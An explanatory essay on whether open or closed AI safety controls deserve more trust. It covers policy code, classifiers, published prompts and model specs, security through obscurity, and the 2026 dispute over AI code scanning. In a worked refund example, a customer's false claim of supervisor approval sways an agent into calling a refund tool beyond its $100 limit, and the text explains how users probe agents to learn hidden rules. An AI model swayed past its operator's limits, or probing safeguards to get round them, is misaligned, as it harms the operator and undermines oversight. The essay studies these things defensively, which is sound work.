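# Whether AI safety controls open to inspection are more trustworthy than closed ones

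## AI safety controls and the degrees to which they can be inspected

An AI safety control is any mechanism that limits what an AI system may say or do. Companies put them on chatbots, coding tools and, increasingly, agents, which are AI systems that use other software to do things such as search databases, send emails or move money. Some controls are written rules that ordinary software enforces. Others are separate machine-learning models, or behaviors that a developer has trained into the main model.

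Anyone can download and read some safety controls, while others stay on their makers' servers and outsiders learn about them only by encountering them in use. An *inspectable control* has rules, code or weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) that someone other than its maker can examine. Only the maker can examine the workings of a *closed control*. Whether people have better grounds for relying on an inspectable control depends a good deal on the control and on which parts its maker has opened.

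### One refund request, four controls

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent built on a large language model. The agent can look up orders and call a payment tool to issue refunds. The shop allows it to refund up to $100 within 30 days of delivery, and staff handle everything else.

A customer asks the agent for a $240 refund on headphones that arrived 45 days ago, and says a supervisor has already approved it. The customer also mentions that the headphones fell down the stairs at home, and asks the agent to write a report blaming the courier.

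The message first passes through a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, here "let through" and "hold for fraud review". The classifier gives each message a score, and the shop holds any message that scores above a chosen threshold. Developers usually train such a model on thousands of examples labelled according to a written policy. The model is never given the policy itself and has to infer the rule from what the labelled examples have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. This customer's message is polite and resembles an ordinary complaint, so it scores below the threshold and goes through.

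The next control is the system prompt, a text that the operator places ahead of every conversation. The shop's prompt includes the sentence "Do not refund more than $100; refer larger claims to staff." Models mostly follow such instructions, but nothing forces them to, because the instruction and the customer's story about the supervisor are both text, and the model's output depends on both. Suppose that this time the model follows the story instead of the instruction and produces a call to the payment tool for $240.

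The shop's prompt contains nothing about couriers, but the model declines to write the false report because its developer trained it to decline requests for help with fraud. The shop cannot edit this refusal, which is stored in the model's weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned.

Last, the $240 call reaches the policy code: rules in a formal language, enforced by ordinary software outside the model. In Cedar, a policy language that Amazon Web Services released as open source, the shop's rule could look like this:

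```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.amount <= 100 &&
  context.days_since_delivery <= 30
};
```

Cedar denies any action that no rule permits, so the refund fails on both counts. The engine receives an amount and a number of days but not the conversation, so the supervisor story cannot affect the decision. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) make this separation their main argument for policy code over classifiers and prompt instructions. The same request always gets the same answer, and if the engine breaks down, their software blocks the action by default.

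The drawback is that a policy engine like this one governs actions but not conversation, so it would not stop the shop's agent from *promising* the customer $240. Mondl and colleagues ran into this limit when they replayed recorded runs of an agent that handles medical records. In one batch of 49 runs, with prompts written to manipulate the agent, their Cedar rules blocked 42. Of the other seven, five contained no tool call because the model itself had refused, and two only retrieved records. Cedar is also stateless, meaning that it evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. If the shop wants a monthly limit per customer, another part of its software has to keep the running total and pass it to Cedar.

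The classifier and the trained refusal are both *learned safeguards*, meaning their behaviour comes from training. The prompt instruction is a hybrid, because its rule is a plain English sentence that is easy to check, while its enforcement depends entirely on what the model has learned about following instructions. Someone who reads the instruction learns what the shop asked for, but much less about what the agent will do.

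### Trust, trustworthiness and error rates

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a control, and trustworthiness is how far the control deserves that reliance. People can trust a control that does not deserve it or distrust one that does. For example, a published rulebook can reassure a customer even if it does not work.

For a classifier, a large part of trustworthiness comes down to counting mistakes. Suppose 1,000 messages reach the shop in a week and 50 of them are attempts at fraud. The classifier holds 60 messages, of which 40 really are fraudulent. The 10 frauds that it let through are *false negatives*, and the 20 honest customers whom it held up are *false positives*. *Recall* is the share of the frauds that it caught, 40 out of 50, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that were right, 40 out of 60, or about 67%. Researchers often combine the two into a single number,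 the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is about 73%. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but wrongly flags more honest customers, so the same model can have different error rates in two shops that set different thresholds. OpenAI uses this trade-off in domains such as biology and self-harm. A small, fast classifier with high recall flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower model reviews what it flags.

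Policy code also produces errors, though of a different kind. Cedar will correctly determine whether 240 is more than 100, but the shop may have written the wrong limit into the policy.

### Four questions about inspectability

"Open" and "closed" are too coarse for the controls that companies actually use. Four questions sort them better.

The maker of a safety control may disclose the text of its rules, its code, weights, training data, thresholds or test results. If the control is policy code, the rules and the engine's code make up nearly all of it. For a classifier trained on labels, the rule text is only the guidance the labellers used, and someone who has the weights but not the threshold still cannot tell which messages the control blocks.

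A safety control may be open to the public, paying customers, an auditor under contract or a regulator. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. The report must include the system prompt and describe the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them and which topics it should refuse (Measure 7.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency*, 2025). A regulator can therefore inspect a system prompt that is closed to everybody else.

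Controls differ in what inspectors may do with them. Reading a control is the weakest right. Running it on one's own computer, testing it at will and changing it are stronger rights, and they depend on the licence as well as on having the files. Researchers distinguish *query access*, which allows only sending inputs and seeing outputs, from *full access*, which includes the code or weights.

A published rule is a copy, which may differ from the rule the live system runs. A shop that runs Cedar on its own server can check that the two match, but a customer using the shop's chat cannot, unless the shop offers something like attestation, a hardware-backed signed statement of which program ran.

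Answered for some well-known controls, the questions give rather different profiles.

| Control | What the public gets | Rights | Tie to the live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | The engine's code, but not each operator's rules | Read, run, test, change | Operators can check their own copy |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Weights and some test results | Read, run, test, change | Operators can check their own copy |
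| Anthropic's chat prompts | One version of the core text | Read | Anthropic's word |
| xAI's Grok prompts | Prompt texts | Read, reuse | xAI's word, with a known mismatch in July 2025 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Intended behaviour, change log, test scenarios | Read, reuse | Indirect, through tests of behaviour |
| OpenAI's Safety Reasoner | A description and a few scores | Query access, through products | OpenAI's word |

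Cedar is the most open to inspection, but only its engine is open. The $100 refund limit is the shop's own rule, which the shop may keep private, so a customer who knows that the shop uses Cedar still knows almost nothing about its refunds.

### An open classifier that takes its policy as input

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b (roughly 120 and 20 billion weights). Unlike the shop's fraud classifier, it takes two inputs each time it runs, a policy written by the operator and the content to judge under that policy. It returns a verdict with its reasoning, and the operator decides what to do with the verdict. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the open-safety-tools organisation ROOST, calls this approach "bring-your-own-policy". The shop could write a page on what counts as refund fraud, send it with every message, and change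 the control the next morning by editing the page. To make the same change, a conventional classifier would need new labelled examples and another round of training.

The operator writes the policy and so can read it, and anyone can download the models' weights under a permissive licence and run or modify them. Security experts disagree about this release. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) describes the models as open-sourced, but OpenAI's term, "open-weight", is more exact because the company did not publish the examples it trained them on. The verdict also depends on billions of weights, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads Cedar.

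OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning these models display can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not match the policy the model was supposed to interpret. The reasoning gives an operator useful clues about why a message failed, but it is not a reliable record. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better, and that the new models are slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content.

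### Published prompts

Most large AI companies do not publish their system prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts of their leading systems.

Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude chat apps since August 2024 and logs the changes. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, praises the practice but notes that it leaves out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent products. The published prompts also do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build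 on Claude. The refund agent would run through an API, so Anthropic's published prompt would not apply to it.

A business that deploys an agent might not know everything that goes into it. In August 2025, Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without supplying it, and got the right answer. This suggests that OpenAI adds a hidden prompt before the developer's own.

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, came to publication through an accident. In May 2025 Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt by someone who had got round its review process, and promised to put its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI traced them to specific lines in the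 prompt, which Willison (2025) quotes, among them one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. That line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. He put the gap down to xAI's manual way of updating the public copy. Whatever the cause, anyone who had carefully read the public prompts beforehand would have missed the sentence that mattered.

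The prompt repository on the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, last changed on 18 November 2025, while several of its other projects there were updated in August and September 2026. It seems more likely that the company stopped publishing changes to its prompts than that the prompts stayed the same, but outsiders cannot check. This may be why Willison, in April 2026, called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems.

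### Published intentions for trained behaviour

Nobody can read a trained refusal the way they can read a prompt, but a developer can publish the behavior it was aiming for. OpenAI's Model Spec is the most detailed public example. It ranks instructions in a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI's own rules first, then those of developers such as the shop, then those of users such as the customer, so the $100 limit outranks the plea for $240. Some rules are hard limits that neither developers nor users can lift, and the rest are defaults that they can change.

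OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the change as a response to models that take more consequential actions and meet situations their instructions do not cover. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the public change log on GitHub also lists new guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command much as before. Because both texts were public, an outsider like him could also see that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects down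 to a level where users can override it, a change he objected to.

Anyone who inspects OpenAI's Model Spec is reading a statement of intent. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and says that the company usually writes it up to three months ahead of what its models do. The models may not match the Spec because training lags behind the text or accidentally teaches conflicting behaviour. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones elsewhere. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that the company said again, with the October revision, that current models do not yet fully match the Spec. OpenAI has at least released a set of test scenarios based on the Spec, which outsiders can use to measure the gap.

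Anthropic's counterpart is a "constitution" that it uses to train Claude. The company released the full text in January 2026, free for anyone to reuse, after a user had already extracted much of it from a model. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) puts the document's length at more than 35,000 tokens (word fragments), over ten times that of the system prompt Anthropic published for the same model.

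### Closed classifiers with partly public rules

OpenAI modelled gpt-oss-safeguard on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that checks images and video as they are generated and reviews text in sensitive domains. OpenAI says this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. Outsiders can read the company's usage policies and Model Spec, but OpenAI says the Spec does not record every internal policy distinction, and the weights and thresholds remain private. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which Nolan describes as small language models that check a larger model's output against written policies, can be inspected to a similar degree. Users can usually see that something blocked their request, but often cannot tell whether it was a classifier, a prompt or a trained refusal.

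### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The question of whether open controls are more trustworthy than closed ones can mean two things. It can mean whether opening a given control would give people better grounds for relying on it, or whether the open controls available today are better than the closed ones. The answers can differ, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the other.

OpenAI tested its open and closed classifiers side by side. In the hardest test, each model judged content under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right on every policy. OpenAI reports 52.2% for the closed Safety Reasoner, against 46.3% and 43.6% for the larger and smaller open models. On a public moderation dataset from 2022, the F1 scores were nearly identical, at 82.8% for the closed model and 82.9% for both open ones. On ToxicChat, a public set of real user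 queries, the closed model scored 81.3%, against 79.3% and 79.9% for the open models.

The closed product does somewhat better or about equally well on these tests, which matters to an organization that has to choose a classifier now. But the models differ in more than openness, so the scores cannot isolate its effect. If OpenAI published the weights of Safety Reasoner, the model would still score 52.2%, but outsiders could check that score, look for cases the model gets wrong, and use those cases against it.

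Outsiders can only partly check even the open models. Anyone can run gpt-oss-safeguard on the 2022 dataset, but OpenAI obtained its 82.9% with internal safety policies as the input, and the multi-policy test set is also internal. An outsider can score the model using their own policy, and that score may well be more useful to the shop than OpenAI's, but it would not confirm OpenAI's result.

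## The objection to security through obscurity

An outsider who can read a safety control to check it can also look for a way around it, so companies have an obvious reason to keep their controls closed. The standard reply from security engineers is that a defence should not depend on secrecy about how it works. They call such dependence *security through obscurity*, usually as an insult. They developed the reply for ciphers and later for ordinary software, so it applies most directly to policy code, which is ordinary software.

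### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch professor of German in Paris, published a long article on military ciphers. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages that armies needed to protect, and an army in the field could expect the enemy to capture some of its equipment and people. Kerckhoffs therefore set six requirements for a military cipher. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, by Gantmann and Akhawe, reprints them in English translation. The first is that nobody can break the cipher in practice. The second is that the system must "not demand secrecy" and can fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. The third is that its users can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. The last three are that the cipher works over a telegraph, that one person can carry and operate it, and that it is easy to use. According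 to Kerckhoffs, everyone agreed on the last three requirements but not on the first three.

Kerckhoffs's principle, as engineers now state it, is that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, shortened this in 1949 to "the enemy knows the system".

The principle is a working assumption for designers, not a recommendation to publish. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, quoted in the reference article *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, notes that Kerckhoffs recommended neither publishing everything nor keeping everything secret, only that the system should remain secure if the enemy has a copy. A former official of the US National Security Agency's computer security centre once told Bellovin that people there assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

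Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the idea to computers in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, under the name "open design". In a passage reproduced by the security blog Shostack + Friends (2005), they argue that protection should rest on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance. They expected that many reviewers could then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and that a sceptical user could become convinced that the system was good enough. A customer deciding whether to rely on an AI safety control is in much the same position as that user.

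### The argument step by step

The objection is that protection should not depend on secrecy, because attackers will learn the design anyway, secrecy keeps out people who would have helped, and it makes the people inside too confident.

Attackers can learn a design by capturing a device and taking it apart, by bribing staff, or by running the software under a debugger, a tool that shows a program's internal state. With an online service, they can often just experiment. A customer who wants to know the shop's refund limit can ask for $90, then $100, then $110, and have the answer within minutes. Secrecy still slows such people down, and the delay may be worthwhile if each attempt is expensive or the secret soon goes out of date.

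The claim about helpful reviewers is the "many eyes" argument. The programmer Eric Raymond gave it its best-known form: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe the practices that security researchers have built on it. The company RSA offered prizes to anyone who could break its challenges. The US standards agency NIST chooses encryption methods through contests that require every entrant to publish a full description. Many software makers pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws, and academics publish papers devoted to attacking other people's systems. Kerckhoffs was already breaking his contemporaries' ciphers in print in 1883, and he defended this by arguing that officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making elementary mistakes with their own.

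However, Hall and colleagues cite the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's point that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix what they find. People who use free software have little incentive to study it. Many prominent AI tools also have terms of service that forbid or discourage the research that would find flaws. How many flaws reviewers of policy code find therefore has to be measured, not assumed from the "many eyes" slogan.

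A long record without a reported break may only mean that nobody has tried to break the system. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, by the security engineer Ross Anderson, gives the example of the special processors that banks use to protect the PINs of cash-machine customers. These had been around for about 20 years, and few people outside the payments industry had taken any notice of them, when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others quickly found more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

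If all this is right, a maker should design a control as though attackers had a copy. But a company could do that and still publish nothing. The argument for publishing also needs either reviewers who would examine the control or sceptical users who want to check it themselves.

### Secret keys and secret designs

Every secure system keeps something secret, and much of the dispute over obscurity comes from treating all secrets alike. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives two reasons why a key makes a better secret than a design. First, different people can use different keys at different times, so losing one does limited damage, whereas a maker can't easily give every customer a different algorithm. Second, if a computer generates the key at random, anyone can calculate how hard it is to guess, but nobody can do the same for how a program works. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸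 possible values, so an attacker trying a trillion per second would need about five billion billion years on average.

Military planners sometimes have no cryptographic key to rely on. They can't encrypt a troopship, so they have to keep its route secret.

In the refund example, the credential that the agent's software uses to call the payment tool serves as a key. If it leaks, the shop cancels it and issues another. The Cedar rule is part of the design, and it passes Kerckhoffs's test because a customer who has read the $100 limit and asks for $240 gets the same denial as one who hasn't. Gantmann and Akhawe think people too often forget Kerckhoffs's requirement that users can change the key. Forgetting it is serious for a company that relies on a hidden design, because once the design is out, the company has to rebuild the product to have a secret design again.

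### Obscurity as an extra layer

Hall and colleagues call the idea that hiding a system helps to protect it "in a technical sense *correct*", a concession that defenders of openness often skip. If a company builds in the best security it can and also declines to explain how the system works, attackers have to figure that out before they can start on the rest. The British codebreakers who attacked the German Enigma machine lost time this way because, as Bellovin points out in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, they did not know how the keyboard connected to the rotors, a detail that had nothing to do with the key. Bellovin still advises against relying on such obstacles.

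Hall and colleagues nevertheless favour openness, for two reasons. The first is that relying on obscurity is risky and gives a false sense of security. This is sound, but it only counts against obscurity as the main defence, and a company that hides a well-built system isn't relying on the hiding. The second reason applies even to that company. They argue that, over decades, opacity has tended to weaken designs indirectly, because nobody outside finds the flaws, other designers don't learn from them, and makers feel less pressure to fix them. A company that hides its system is therefore less likely to build it well or to keep it secure.

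Hall and colleagues cite anonymised data as evidence. Organisations used to publish supposedly anonymous records, including AOL searches and Netflix viewing histories, until researchers publicly identified people in them. Earlier warnings had changed little, but the demonstrations made organisations more careful and encouraged work on differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a dataset reveals about any one person. The case shows that public attacks can change behaviour, but it doesn't show how often a hidden system would have done worse than the same system in the open. Hall and colleagues also don't treat openness as an absolute rule, and say that it doesn't require disclosing every detail.

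### Anderson's equivalence result

Hiding a design can slow down both attackers and helpful reviewers. In 2002, Anderson of Cambridge University proved that these two effects cancel exactly under standard assumptions from software reliability theory.

Suppose that a program contains a large number of flaws, and that each hour of random testing has a small chance εᵢ of exposing flaw number *i*. Testers fix every flaw as soon as they find it. The chance that flaw *i* survives *t* hours of testing is then e^(−εᵢt), and the expected rate at which testers are finding new flaws at that point is

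rate = Σ εᵢ e^(−εᵢt)

Anderson's main text omits the factor εᵢ in front of this sum. This looks like a mistake, since his appendix includes the factor and the result does not follow without it.

After *t* hours, the flaws that were easy to find (εᵢ well above 1/*t*) have almost all gone. The very obscure ones (εᵢ well below 1/*t*) are still there but hardly ever show up. Most of the sum therefore comes from flaws with εᵢ close to 1/*t*, and a little calculus shows that no single flaw can contribute more than about 0.37/*t*. If the remaining flaws are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, with as many between one in 100 and one in 1,000 as between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, the density of flaws at ε is K/ε and the sum becomes an integral:

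∫ (K/ε) · ε e^(−εt) dε = K/t

Anderson argues in an appendix, by analogy with thermodynamics, that the rate of new flaws in a large program stays close to K/*t* over a wide range of testing times *t*, where the constant K depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the testing time therefore only halves the rate of new flaws. This result agrees with a finding from IBM's mainframe software in the 1980s that a program needs at least 100,000 hours of testing to run 100,000 hours between failures.

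Now suppose that the maker publishes the code, and that this makes everybody λ times faster at finding flaws. The reviewers' *t* hours now do the work of λ*t* hours, so an attacker working at the old speed would find flaws at a rate of K/(λ*t*). But the attacker has also become λ times faster:

λ × K/(λt) = K/t

The attacker is exactly as well off as before. Anderson instead starts from open code and supposes that flaws become λ times harder to find, but λ cancels in the same way.

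To see what the cancellation depends on, suppose K is 20, testers put in 10,000 hours, and λ is 4, the middle of the 3 to 5 range Anderson quotes for mature systems.

| Who can use the source code | Attacker's rate (flaws per hour) | Hours of attack per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Neither testers nor attackers | 20 / 10,000 | 500 |
| Both testers and attackers | 4 × 20 / 40,000 | 500 |
| Attackers only | 4 × 20 / 10,000 | 125 |
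| Testers only | 20 / 40,000 | 2,000 |

The third row describes public code that no friendly reviewer reads. The last row describes a company that keeps its code private and has its own staff test it thoroughly, and on these numbers that company does best. Anderson knew about this case and thought it would rarely matter, because a commercial product might have dozens of paid testers who can see the code, and then tens of thousands of outside users who try it without the code. The outsiders' combined hours soon far outweigh the insiders', even if λ is as high as 100.

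Some readers took the theorem to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones, but Anderson rejected that reading. He compared the theorem to one in economics, under which several kinds of auction bring in the same revenue on average in ideal conditions. In practice, governments that sold mobile-phone spectrum raised very different sums after small changes to the auction rules. Such a theorem is useful for identifying which conditions to check. Here, the conditions are that the flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that the maker fixes each one immediately.

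### What breaks the symmetry

Makers do not fix flaws immediately. According to a study that Anderson cites, IBM fixed mainframe bugs, on average, the eighth time customers reported them. If reviewers of an open program publish 12 flaws a year and users take 30 days to install each fix, then on an average day attackers can read about roughly one flaw that is still unpatched (12 × 30/365 ≈ 1). If users patch in three days, the average falls to about 0.1. Openness leads people to find and publish more flaws, so it may do more harm than good to an organisation that is slow to patch.

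Friendly reviewers are often volunteers who tend to fix whatever annoys them, and few will spend a month on smartcard drivers. Attackers are often paid, and a hostile government can hire someone to do that work. Anderson argues that security depends on the scrutiny a component actually gets, not the scrutiny it could get in theory. This is a serious problem for the "many eyes" argument when the code is too dull to attract volunteers.

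K/*t* describes a program that has settled down, which isn't true of one whose code has just been opened after years of secrecy. Attackers immediately become four times faster, but the 10,000 hours of testing already done were at the slower rate, so an attacker now needs 125 hours per flaw instead of 500. After another 10,000 hours of testing, this time with the code, the figure is 625, compared with 1,000 if the company had stayed closed. After 90,000 hours of testing with the code, it is about 4,600, compared with 5,000. The attacker permanently saves 375 hours per flaw. This matters less as both figures grow, but the company is noticeably worse off for a long time and has to fix many more flaws.

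Attackers also need only one flaw, while defenders have to find that same flaw first. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take an average of a billion hours to find. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, and so has about a 0.1% chance of having fixed the one the attacker uses. Adding reviewers therefore barely helps in such a system.

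Other asymmetries favour openness. Programmers who know that strangers will read their code may write it more carefully, which lowers K. Anderson had also long seen vendors keep quiet about flaws until somebody threatened to publish them. He noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so, presumably, far more hours of testing. He inferred that Linux made up for having less testing through better code or more effective reporting. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the number of reported flaws also depends on how many people are looking. Anderson called for data on programs that had split into an open and a closed version.

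### When disclosure helps

Peter Swire approached the problem through two contradictory slogans. Computer scientists say that there is no security through obscurity, and soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) distinguishes four cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
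|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military and intelligence |

In the public domain case, everyone already has the information, so disclosure changes nothing. In the information sharing case, disclosure can help both attackers and defenders, so defenders try to tell only their allies, as when banks warn one another about a fraud in progress.

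Whether secrecy helps defenders depends largely on whether attackers can try again. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit in a path, covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but the trespasser's friends will walk around it, and if one of them posts its location online, so will everybody else. The owner can restore the surprise by digging new pits between attacks. A hidden camera is different because trespassers can walk past it many times without learning where it is. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption are more like the pit, because attackers can easily probe them many times and share what they learn.

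An AI agent that talks to the public is very easy to probe. If a rule blocks certain refunds, users can learn about it by having requests refused, so keeping the rule secret gives little protection. It is harder for them to learn what staff look for when they read a log the next morning, so a shop has a better case for keeping that secret.

Swire also found that disclosure helps more when many third parties use the same system, defenders have no private way to communicate with one another, and nobody can order everyone to install a fix. Cedar's engine fits that description, since any shop that uses it benefits when an engineer at another shop reports a flaw. The shop's own refund rule fits much less well, because nobody else runs it.

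There is some direct evidence that disclosure can help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on software flaws that their finders disclosed to everyone at once with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. However, these were specific, known flaws, and a published design only gives attackers a place to look for flaws, which is much less useful to them than a known one.

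### The 2026 dispute over AI scanning

In 2026 AI models became good enough at finding flaws in code that several organisations reconsidered whether to publish their own code. On 15 April the scheduling company Cal.com announced that it would close its main code after five years as an open-source project. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, co-founder Bailey Pumfleet argues that finding flaws used to take a skilled person a long time, but that anyone can now point an AI at public code and scan it systematically. He compares open source to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He also complains that AI scanners report different flaws from one another, so a company never knows when it has found them all. Cal.com kept open a version for hobbyists, called Cal.diy, but says its commercial code has since diverged from it, with rewritten login and data handling.

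The figures in circulation on how much source code helps an AI attacker come from people who sell security testing. Slashdot, relaying a ZDNet report, quotes Huzaifa Ahmad, the chief executive of Hex Security, as saying that open-source applications are "5-10x easier to exploit". In a post on Cal.com's site, Ahmad reports that access to source code raised the detection of flaws by about 20% on a public benchmark, and adds that being closed doesn't make a company safe by default. The two claims don't strictly conflict, because detection rate and ease of exploitation are different quantities, but they could give a reader very different ideas of the danger. Strix, another vendor, which had been working with Cal.com and whose scanner is open source, published *Open Source Isn't Dead* (2026) on the day of the announcement. Because all of these claims come from interested parties, it would be a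 mistake to base a policy on any of them.

Even if the larger number were right, it would not settle whether closing the code improves security. In Anderson's model, λ cancels whether it is 1.2 or 10, provided that it applies equally to attackers and the maker's own testers. Closing the code helps only if the testers keep the advantage that attackers lose.

The forum-software company Discourse replied to Cal.com that it would stay open. It argued that AI tools can attack a running service without the source, and that a web application sends much of its code to the user's browser anyway. Closing the repository would therefore hide only part of the system from attackers while shutting out most of the defenders. Discourse also described its own scanning, in which an AI goes through hundreds of components one at a time and lists possible flaws. An AI agent then tries to write a test that demonstrates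 each flaw in a full working copy of the software, and only demonstrated flaws go to a human. One monthly release fixed 50 security issues found through such scans. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at retail prices, or about $50 on a subscription.

The 50 fixes complicate the case for both sides. Public scrutiny gave Discourse a reason to look harder at its own code, and the company says it can patch every site it hosts within hours. But the code had been public for 13 years, hundreds of outsiders had contributed security patches, and the scans still turned up flaws. Discourse's own staff found them, with tools that work just as well on private code.

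This weakens Anderson's reason for setting aside the last row of the table. He assumed that outside testers would always put in far more hours than insiders who can see the code. If a company can buy a thorough scan for the price of a dinner, it can do much of that testing itself, and a closed company that scans constantly and patches quickly may well be harder to attack than an open one. But a closed company might not keep this up when nobody outside can tell. Discourse says openness creates a "useful urgency". It also suspects that Cal.com's real motives were commercial, such as stopping competitors from copying the code, though it offers no evidence specific to Cal.com. Cal.com's product may now be safer, but outsiders have less reason to believe so, because customers have to take the company's word for the state of its code.

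NHS England, which runs digital services for the English health system, went further than Cal.com. On 29 April it sent staff an internal note, SDLC-8, that made repositories private by default. Terence Eden, a technologist who used to write the government's open-source guidance, published the note on his blog, shkspr.mobi. Code could stay public only if the need was exceptional and the Engineering Board formally approved it. Linuxiac's *NHS England May Make Public GitHub Repositories Private Over AI Concerns* (2026) reported that teams had until 6 May to request an exemption before the change on 11 May. The note named Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had released in April to selected partners for defensive security work.

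Eden objected that most of the repositories held data sets, design components, guidance and internal tools that nobody could use to cause a security incident. He also pointed out that the closure came too late, since others had already copied the code, and he helped to back up all of it. During the pandemic the health service had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, which ran on millions of phones, and by Eden's account this led to no security incidents. Root.cz's *Britové se bojí Mythosu a mění pravidla pro veřejné repozitáře* reports that NHS England called the closure temporary but gave no end date. It also reports that NHS England had removed its open-source policy pages in December 2025, before Mythos, and that a source who worked with the organisation attributed this partly to doubts about whether it could maintain open software. If that is right, NHS England was already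 struggling to maintain its open code before AI gave it a new reason to hide it.

A scan of British public-sector code later in the year found examples of such neglect. Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security firm ControlPlane ran two widely available Claude models over 349 public codebases from 33 organisations and found vulnerabilities in about two thirds of them, as ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* reported. The worst was a login credential that the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England, had left on GitHub for 18 months. It gave access to the organisation's shared files and employees' private storage. The Inspectorate says it fixed the problem within 20 minutes of the report and that nobody had stolen any data.

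This is a very poor result for "many eyes". The code was public, the flaws were simple, and for a long time no friendly reviewer got them fixed. It matches the row of Anderson's table in which only attackers use the source. But the findings also give little support to closing the code. In Scotland, an administrator's key was in the code that a government data portal sent to every visitor's browser, according to Infobae's *Un investigador usó IA de Anthropic para hallar más de 100 fallas* (2026), so a private repository would not have hidden it. A private repository would have kept the Planning Inspectorate's credential from the public, but that was a leaked key, and Kerckhoffs never suggested publishing keys. Nesbitt-Smith told *Wired* that closing the repositories without first fixing the flaws would be the worst outcome, because attackers probably have copies already.

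### What the UK government keeps closed

In *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, the UK government tells departments to keep publishing code by default. It accepts that source code can help an attacker by reducing uncertainty and speeding up analysis, and that AI may increase this advantage. But it judges the effect to be modest compared with the flaws themselves and the time organisations take to fix them. Departments that publish code must therefore have a named owner for it, a working address for security reports, automatic scanning, and deadlines for patches. A department that can't manage this should find the staff or retire the system, rather than treat making the code private as a fix.

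A department that wants an exception must write a short threat model naming the attacker, what publication would add, and a realistic path to harm. The exception must be narrow and must expire unless renewed. This is close to Swire's approach, with the burden of proof on the department that wants secrecy. The judgement that the advantage is modest rests on what the government calls user research, and the guidance gives no measurement that an outsider could use to check it.

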